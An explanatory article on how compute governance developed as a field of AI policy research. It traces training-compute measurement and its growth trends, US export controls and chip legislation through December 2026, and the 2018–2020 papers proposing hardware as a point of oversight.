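# How Compute Governance Developed as a Field of AI Policy Research

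## What compute governance is and what its founders claimed

Compute governance is the study and practice of steering artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for that power, whether it refers to chips, clusters of chips or the calculations they perform. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) describe the practice as using compute "as a lever to pursue AI policy goals". These goals range from limiting misuse to supporting a domestic industry and competing with another state. A government can monitor compute to learn who is building advanced AI, for instance by requiring companies to report their largest projects. It can shift compute towards work it favours by paying for university researchers' computer time. It can also enforce rules by withholding compute or requiring limits in the hardware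 itself.

AI developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but the argument for focusing on compute is that chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are published, and which nobody can then take back. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip stays in one place and draws electricity, its holder can unplug it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. The field is concerned with industrial quantities of these chips. The paper recommends excluding small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI from any scheme, which would exempt household laptops.

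### AI chips and the operations they perform

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic inside AI models, which consists of huge numbers of similar, independent calculations. An ordinary computer's central processing unit (CPU) works through most tasks in sequence. An AI chip performs many calculations at once, often with less precise numbers, which AI models tolerate. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explain these basics in *AI Chips*, an April 2020 primer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They describe three types: graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for images; field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture; and application-specific integrated circuits, which have one fixed purpose.

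Khan and Mann estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs. They equated a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU improvement at the historical pace. They also found that using older AI chips instead of the newest ones raises total costs at least tenfold, mainly because of electricity. This second comparison matters more for policy, because there would be little point in denying anyone the newest chips if older ones did the job nearly as cheaply.

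Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at CSET, told the Associated Press that there is no completely agreed definition of an AI chip. US export rules avoid this problem by setting numerical limits, mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

The usual unit for the work that chips do is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in a format that allows for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Writers often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which is a measure of speed.

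The total compute used to train a model is the number of chips multiplied by their average speed and the training time. Suppose that 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, train a model for 100 days and average a third of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act but below the threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Developers have increased all three factors. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer training and 27% from better chips.

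### Training and inference

During training, a model processes large amounts of data while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but models produce billions of answers. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from the chip designer Nvidia and from Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 80 to 90% of the AI work on their hardware.

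Even so, the early proposals concentrate on training, because training a leading model ties up thousands of connected chips in a large data centre. Once training is over, the model is a file that its owner can publish or a thief can copy, and a single copy may need only a few dozen chips to run. A regulator who waits for deployment therefore has to find many small and mobile targets, some of them in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment need to be accompanied by rules on development. They mention a weakness in their argument in a footnote. A developer can also get better results by using more compute at inference, for example by running many copies of a model and choosing the best answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include that compute.

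### From design firm to data centre

A design firm, most often Nvidia, lays out a chip's circuits with specialised software that mostly comes from US companies. Nvidia sends its designs to another company's fabrication plant, or "fab", which builds the circuits on discs of silicon. For the most advanced chips, the fab usually belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and depends on machines that print fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes those machines. After testing and packaging, the chips go into servers in data centres. A few AI developers own their data centres, but most rent capacity over the internet from a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China.

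When the field took shape, a few firms dominated the supply chain for advanced chips. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Analysts call a stage of the supply chain a chokepoint when so few firms or countries control it that they can deny others access. Large clusters of these chips are also conspicuous because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that one Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

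A government can regulate each transfer along the compute supply chain. It can restrict the machines that go to a chip factory, the chips that cross a border, or the hours of computing that a cloud provider sells.

### Export controls

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send a product or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to advance national security, foreign policy and economic objectives. These objectives can conflict, because refusing a licence also prevents a sale.

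A seller first finds the classification number that covers its chip, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the seller must apply to BIS, which grants or refuses the licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a control that also covers later re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, even by people who had no part in the original deal. Whether that control requires a licence depends on what the seller knows about the chip's eventual use. Export controls work through paperwork and the threat of penalties, and do not by themselves reveal where a chip is.

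Controls on chip shipments also don't stop anyone from renting chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the US chip rules left Chinese firms free to train models on cloud providers' chips, inside or outside China.

### Two groups and seven claims

The ideas came from two groups who worked side by side but had different aims. AI governance researchers at OpenAI and at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge wanted ways to see and check what every developer was doing, including developers in their own countries. National-security analysts who studied the semiconductor industry at CSET and the Center for a New American Security wanted the United States and its allies to keep their lead in chips and keep China dependent on buying them.

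The two groups overlapped in people as well as ideas. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed ways for AI companies to back up their promises with evidence. Most of its authors came from AI companies, universities and governance institutes, but they also included Saif Khan of CSET, whose primer on AI chips came out the same month, and Paul Scharre and Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security. Both groups focused on hardware because they thought software was too easy to copy. They had less reason to agree on whom to watch, or on whether to bring foreign buyers under common rules or hold them back as rivals.

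Between them, the two groups made seven claims on which much of the later policy rests:

1. Analysts can measure training compute, and it tracks AI progress, as OpenAI argued in 2018 in its analysis *AI and Compute*.
2. The chip supply chain has chokepoints that will hold if the United States and its allies protect them, as Khan argued in 2021 in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*.
3. Governments can count chips and keep them from chosen buyers, a prospect that follows from the view of Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that hardware is more centralised and easier to monitor than software or data.
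4. Training compute is a usable sign of which models need oversight, at least among the most advanced general-purpose ones, as Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024.
5. Hardware can help outsiders check a training run, through secure chips and precise records of computing use of the kind that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020.
6. Cloud providers can act as checkpoints because each serves many developers, which led Brundage and colleagues in 2020 to call them "a promising intervention point".
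7. Public compute lets outsiders test what companies say, which is why Brundage and colleagues asked governments in 2020 to fund more of it for academics.

Most of these claims came with conditions, which a fair test has to take into account. Hwang warned that new methods might reduce the need for computing power, and that worries about access to chips might speed up the search for such methods. Khan wrote that only the United States and its allies could supply the critical inputs "for now", and expected heavy Chinese subsidies to erode the lead if nobody acted. Brundage and colleagues promised incremental improvements, not a decisive solution.

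The claims also depend on one another. A seller can keep chips from a buyer only while the buyer cannot get them elsewhere, so losing the chokepoint would weaken every control on sales. A regulator cannot learn what chips compute by counting them, and needs evidence from the hardware, the cloud provider's records or the developer's own account. A measure that tracks capability also does not necessarily track danger. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that surpassed people at predicting protein shapes with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth or less of what GPT-4 used. They accept that a compute rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

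A more general objection is that algorithms become more efficient every year, so they need less compute to reach a given level of performance, and any fixed number of operations yields more capability. Heim and colleagues reply that much depends on whether one fears a certain absolute level of capability or the most capable models of the day. A given level does become cheap to reach and hard to control, but the leading models are likely to stay in the hands of a few large users of compute for as long as extra compute keeps improving performance. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but in making it they concede that compute governance can delay but not prevent the spread of a particular capability.

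*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still uses the founders' vocabulary, describing compute as a "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" stand-in for capability. It also surveys existing policy and criticizes the main legal instruments for assuming, without demonstrating, that the necessary technical checks are feasible.

### Milestones from 2018 to December 2026

Until 2022 the field consisted mostly of papers. The United States then restricted chip sales to China, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic wrote training-compute thresholds into their rules. By late 2026 policymakers in Washington had turned to what happens to chips after they leave the country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the newest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that the seller knows will provide significant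 computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

In Congress, the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. It is one of three candidates for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and Rehman (2026) criticises that version's slow deadlines in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. A separate Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding chip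 restrictions to the defence bill in early December.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Hwang publishes *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* |
| May 2018 | OpenAI publishes *AI and Compute* |
| April 2020 | Brundage and colleagues publish *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* |
| April 2020 | CSET publishes *AI Chips* |
| January 2021 | CSET publishes *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* |
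| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS updates the October 2022 controls |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations |
| 14 February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues publish *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations |
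| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations |
| March 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes the Chip Security Act |
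| 26 June 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the Cloud Security Act |
| 19 November 2026 | The BIS rule on remote access takes effect and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 3 December 2026 | Chip measures for the annual defence bill are still pending |

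## Measuring how much computing power AI training uses

The claim that analysts can measure training compute, and that it tracks progress in AI, goes back to *AI and Compute*, a blog post that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published in May 2018. They estimated how many operations were used to train 15 well-known AI systems. Other researchers extended their trend line, disputed its slope and eventually replaced the 15 systems with a database of thousands. The training-compute thresholds that lawmakers later adopted depend on similar estimates.

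OpenAI counted the compute used to train a single model because it expected that number to be the best guide to how powerful the leading models were. The capacity of the largest data centre would have been misleading, since developers in 2018 could not yet use that many chips on one model. OpenAI said it measured compute because operations can be added up, while progress in algorithms and data is hard to track. It also warned that massive compute sometimes "just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms".

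### Two ways to estimate a training run

One method is to count the operations in the model's design. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, needs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, to process one image. Each pair is two FLOP. During training the program also works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each weight. That costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so an image costs three times as much in training as in use. AlexNet's makers had 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times:

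1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives a figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet, presumably calculated from less rounded inputs. It reported its results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so training AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

Many papers don't describe a model fully enough for this. The analyst can then fall back on chips, average speed and training time, with the average speed estimated as the top speed times the utilisation, the fraction of it that the chips actually reach. OpenAI usually assumed a third for GPUs, going by its own experience. AlexNet's makers reported training for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second:

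2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, within a tenth of the first answer. OpenAI could run the same cross-check on several other systems:

| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
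| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Automated network design | 22 | 31 |

The two methods never differ by much more than 40% here. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size hardly matters when measuring a trend that rises tenfold every year, but it matters a good deal when deciding whether a particular model exceeds a legal threshold.

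For language models, analysts now mostly use a shortcut, which is the counting method in compressed form. In a standard language model each parameter (another word for a weight) takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. That makes two FLOP per parameter per token on the forward pass and six with the backward pass included:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

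Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This calculation is easy because Meta published both numbers. "Mixture of experts" models combine many smaller networks and use only some of them for each token, so the calculation should count only the active parameters, but a developer may publish only the total.

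### The 3.4-month doubling and its critics

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system for playing the board game Go. Better chips explained part of this growth, but more of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and employers paying for them. A typical large result used one to eight GPUs in 2012–2014 and ten to a hundred in the following two years. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, roughly in step with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

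The post also included a now mostly forgotten list of important results that took little compute, which showed that the compute trend didn't measure the importance of ideas. "Attention Is All You Need," a 2017 paper on the list, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero took.

OpenAI thought growth at that pace might last several more years, since the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the growth to continue for another five years. Two months after OpenAI's post appeared, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) compared this growth with the falling price of compute. The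 amount of compute used was growing tenfold each year, but the price of a given amount took between 4 and 12 years to fall tenfold, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a private company would be spending $20 billion on one experiment within 3.5 to 4.5 years, as much as the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government would be spending 1% of GDP on one experiment in five or six years. Even specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by only three or four years. Carey therefore estimated that the trend would end in 3.5 to 10 years, and called these figures upper bounds.

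In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel accepted the data but disagreed with most readers, who took faster growth in compute as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner. If the systems of 2018 had used more compute than people had thought to reach their level of capability, then each unit of compute had contributed less than they had thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. Garfinkel pointed out that in most sciences, people worry when research spending grows quickly and results don't. Drug companies, for example, have spent more and more on research while the rate of new drugs has stayed level.

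This is a good argument about what one should infer from compute alone, and it explains why data on compute needs to be paired with a measure of results. It has done less well as a forecast. Growth in compute slowed, as Garfinkel expected, but progress did not. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year.

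In 2022, with four more years of evidence, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET revisited the question of limits. They extended the 3.4-month doubling trend to find when it would become unsustainable. If compute prices stayed constant, the cost of training a leading model would exceed US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Even large errors in the assumptions shift the date by only a few months because the growth is so fast.

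Lohn and Musser found that chip supply, as well as money, would limit growth. They estimated, generously, that data centres took in 35 million AI chips a year. If the trend had continued, a single model would have needed every chip in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025. Ten times the supply would have extended the trend by only one year. They also worried about coordinating so many processors. Megatron-Turing, a model announced in 2021, was too large for any one processor, so its developers had to spread each copy over 280 GPUs. At that scale, passing results between processors starts to cause congestion, and some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further.

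They concluded that the trend would probably slow rather than end abruptly, and that it might already have started to slow, since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fell below the trend line. Both conclusions have held up. They also predicted that progress would come to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. This is harder to judge, because efficiency and compute have both kept growing.

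### A slower estimate from a larger sample

By the time Lohn and Musser published, a group of researchers had begun to doubt the 3.4-month doubling time. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 onwards, three times as many as any earlier dataset, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of their training compute. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months. Between 2012 and 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, with a plausible range of 4.9 to 6.7.

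Over six years, a doubling time of 3.4 months gives about 21 doublings and 2.4 million-fold growth, while a doubling time of 5.7 months gives fewer than 13 doublings and about 6,300-fold growth. A planner who used the wrong rate would misjudge the computing power used in the largest training run by a factor of nearly 400.

Both teams estimated compute in the same way, and when Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to the years OpenAI had covered, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Their overall results differed because OpenAI's series ended with DeepMind's Go-playing systems, which used far more compute than any other system had, and a few very high points at the end of a short series make the whole trend steeper. After that, growth in the largest training runs slowed sharply. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo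 Zero had in 2017, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have meant more than 500 times as much.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain OpenAI's faster growth estimate with two trends. They argued that from late 2015, a few rich companies had started to train models on 10 to 100 times as much compute as everyone else. The compute used for these large-scale models then grew more slowly, doubling about every 10 months, while compute for ordinary models kept growing at its earlier rate. In their view, OpenAI had mixed the two groups and mistaken the jump between them for growth. The explanation fits, but it rests on 16 to 19 large models, which the team first picked by intuition and later justified with a statistical test. They said they were not confident in the distinction, but their finding of a slower overall rate doesn't depend on it.

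### Epoch AI's database and the figures for 2026

Several of the same researchers went on to build Epoch AI, and their spreadsheet became its database, which now covers over 3,500 models. Epoch AI uses the training compute published by the developer where it can. Otherwise, it estimates the figure from the model's design and data or from the chips and the training time, much as OpenAI did in 2018. It labels each estimate "confident" (within a factor of 3 in either direction), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 30). If a speculative estimate is 10²⁶ operations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷.

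The growth rate has been stable. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year across all the models since 2010 in its data, doubling every 5.6 months, which is almost exactly the rate Sevilla and colleagues had found. Its November 2026 figure for the leading language models is fivefold growth a year since 2020 (with a range of four- to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months.

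The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by now, a year and a half later. Outsiders can't tell whether the leading companies have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate, or whether growth has slowed. The hardware for a larger run exists. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at a utilisation of one third the whole site could repeat Grok 4's training in 12 days.

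The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Compute has grown fivefold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, which implies a similar rise in cost of about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). Companies' total compute spending also covers experiments and answers to users. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's total at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

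These calculations settle the argument of 2018 to 2022 over whether the computing power used in training could keep doubling every 3.4 months. Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that it could not. At that rate, a leading model was projected to cost as much as the United States produces in a year by November 2026. That month has passed, and Anthropic's entire computing bill is running at well under 1% of that amount. But nobody foresaw that developers could afford fivefold growth a year for so long. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs that grow faster than the supply of chips must use a larger share of it or last longer, and neither can go on indefinitely.

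### Why outsiders now find it harder to count

The shortcut formula needs two numbers that the leading companies no longer publish. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), Ritchie, a researcher at Our World in Data, checked the timeline of leading models and found none whose developer had reported training compute. For almost every model from the past year, Epoch AI lacked even a crude estimate. Ritchie notes that the companies must know the figures, since regulators require them. In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026), she and two colleagues argue that companies should have to publish the figures.

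When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred compute from test results. For example, it looked for models above 10²⁵ FLOP by searching for those that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have passed that threshold. This method is reasonable, but it undermines the purpose of measuring compute, which was to have an independent quantity for predicting capability. An analyst who infers compute from capability can't use the estimate to test whether the two are related, and will overestimate the compute used by any company that has found a more efficient method.

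In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute behind its models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, revisited an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one generation of Claude and halved his estimate of the hardware it had needed. McCandlish's "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models probably did use more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

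Nesov's revision also depended on the precision of the calculations, which a FLOP count alone doesn't show. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, much faster, with less precise 8-bit numbers, and 10²⁶ operations of one kind are not the same amount of work as 10²⁶ of the other. Total processing performance, the speed measure in US export rules, adjusts for this difference, but the usual counts of training compute do not. Two companies could therefore both report honestly and still give figures that aren't comparable.

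Even full disclosure of parameters and tokens would no longer be enough to estimate training compute, because training now includes a large second stage. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict text, and six times parameters times tokens gives a good estimate of the operations used. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or pieces of code, and a program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for every token the model writes, before any weights are adjusted. A developer may generate many attempts and discard most of them, and outsiders do not know how many there were or how long they were. The hardware method is also less reliable for this stage, because chips usually run further below their top speed when they generate text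 one token at a time than they do in pre-training, so the old assumption that they run at one third of top speed no longer applies.

It is also less clear what counts as one model. Nesov believes that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep pre-training existing models and release successive versions along the way. The compute total for a fifth version could reasonably include or exclude the compute used for the first four, and the two totals would differ several-fold.

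Some compute never enters a training run. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so more inference gives users better results. Inference capacity for the long tasks of AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Jason Li of Epoch AI in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Companies also use a lot of compute for trial runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes You on how much total compute goes into experiments to find out which training recipes work. In the same article, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly run.

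Counting the compute behind a single model, as OpenAI did in 2018, seems less natural under these conditions. Epoch AI has started to estimate the compute of whole companies instead. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference together. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed that developers report how they divide their compute between such uses, and it has published a snapshot of its own division. A company's total compute is easier to check against chip sales and electricity use than the compute of any one training run. But the total is a poor guide to how capable or dangerous a particular model is, which is what a rule based on training compute is supposed to indicate.

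### Algorithmic efficiency and the ageing of fixed numbers

As algorithms become more efficient, any count of operations becomes outdated. To measure how fast this happens, Danny Hernandez, co-author of the 2018 post, and Tom Brown at OpenAI calculated in 2020 how many operations it took each year to train a network that recognised images as well as AlexNet had. By 2019 it took 44 times fewer than in 2012, which means that the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Lohn and Musser compared a 25-fold efficiency gain in the years to 2018 with the 300,000-fold growth in compute over roughly the same period and concluded that compute had mattered more. They added that efficiency is much harder to measure than compute and improves at different rates in different fields.

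Algorithmic efficiency has improved faster in language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months. More recent figures are largely informed guesses. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. Nesov thinks the new pre-training methods of 2026 alone are worth a tripling of compute. Epoch AI has found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, though this includes cheaper chips and cheaper inference as well as better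 training.

xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Transformer, some observers suspect that xAI, despite its compute, lacked algorithmic improvements that the other companies had made.

Suppose a regulator set a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 because of what a model trained with that much compute could do. Three years later, reaching the same capability would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at the rate Hernandez and Brown found for images, or about 4 × 10²⁴ at the rate Ho and colleagues found for language. The regulator would then miss models with that capability that were trained below the threshold, and at the language rate would have to lower it more than twentyfold to cover them.

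Growth in compute, by contrast, means that a regulator who chose 10²⁶ to single out the few most advanced models would have to raise it. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10²⁶ was Grok 3, in February 2025. Based on the trend at the time, Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The regulator can't make both corrections to one number, so it has to choose between the two aims that Heim and colleagues distinguished. McCandlish's disclosure shows that a fixed number can fail even to single out the most advanced models, since some of the leading models in 2026 fell below it.

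The pseudonymous backslashN saw that disclosure as bad news for several proposed international agreements, which assume that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models take less than 10²⁶ operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's strongest model at the start of the year took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods have since cut that by a factor of three, a copycat would still need 10²⁶. That reply is reasonable for 2026, but it implies a threefold fall in the compute needed in less than a year.

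AI companies have begun to discuss a different measure, pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of its pre-training loss. He suggested that developers agree on loss limits and not pass one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls with either more compute or better algorithms, so a limit on loss would not become outdated as algorithms improve, as a limit on the number of operations does. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his own company's curve and pointed out that loss, like the old formula, does not account for reinforcement learning.

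## The 2018 and 2020 papers that proposed hardware as a point of oversight

While OpenAI was measuring how fast training compute had grown, other researchers were asking what a government or an auditor could do with chips. Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, gave an early answer in March 2018. He thought that the design of chips and the places where companies make and use them affect who controls AI. Most writers on the social effects of AI had mentioned computing power only as one cause of the recent breakthroughs, as a White House report did in 2016.

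Governments, companies and professional bodies were then writing ethical principles for AI engineers. Hwang expected these principles to become harder to enforce as more people used the technology, whereas only a few firms supplied the hardware. TSMC had 59% of contract chipmaking in 2016, and Nvidia had about 73% of the GPU market in late 2017. One advanced factory could cost $20 billion, which kept newcomers out. Governments also had experience regulating and funding the industry. The United States already licensed exports of high-performance computers, and in the 1980s and 1990s it had put $870 million into SEMATECH, a research consortium meant to help American chipmakers compete with Japanese rivals. Hwang therefore proposed mostly tools that governments had used before, such as export controls, trade policy and industrial subsidies, along with new standards for AI hardware.

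Concentration gives a government fewer firms to watch, but it can also hurt the government by leaving it few alternative suppliers. The paper gives the example of the Pentagon, which relied on IBM as its only trusted supplier of the most advanced chips. IBM's factories lost $700 million in 2013 and 2014, and the company then paid the foreign-owned firm GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them over.

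Hwang expected training to stay in a few data centres while specialised chips moved inference onto phones, cameras and other devices. People could then misuse AI on such a device without going through a cloud provider that could notice and stop them. A company would also struggle to correct a flaw that it had wired into millions of chips, so Hwang thought regulators might put more duties on developers before release. Training has stayed concentrated, as Hwang expected, but inference has spread less than expected because later large language models mostly run in data centres.

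Hwang warned that two lines of research might reduce the need for compute: one-shot learning, in which a model learns from very few examples, and transfer learning, in which it applies knowledge from one field to another. A government that restricts chips gives its targets a reason to pursue both. Hwang also described research that increased the need for compute, such as self-play, which replaces collected data with data a program generates by playing against itself. This second tendency proved stronger in the following years. Models did learn tasks from a few examples, but the best-known early case, GPT-3, took more compute to train than the self-play program AlphaGo Zero.

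### Two research agendas from 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, came out a month before Hwang's paper. It discusses hardware in an appendix of questions for further research. One idea was to build security into AI chips. A chip might, for instance, stop anyone from copying a trained model off it without first deleting the original, which would limit the number of copies. Tamper-proof chips might also let an organisation credibly promise to run a system safely, by fixing some of its rules in hardware that would break if anyone interfered with it. The report also notes that secure processors cost much more than ordinary ones and that a manufacturer could secretly weaken its own product.

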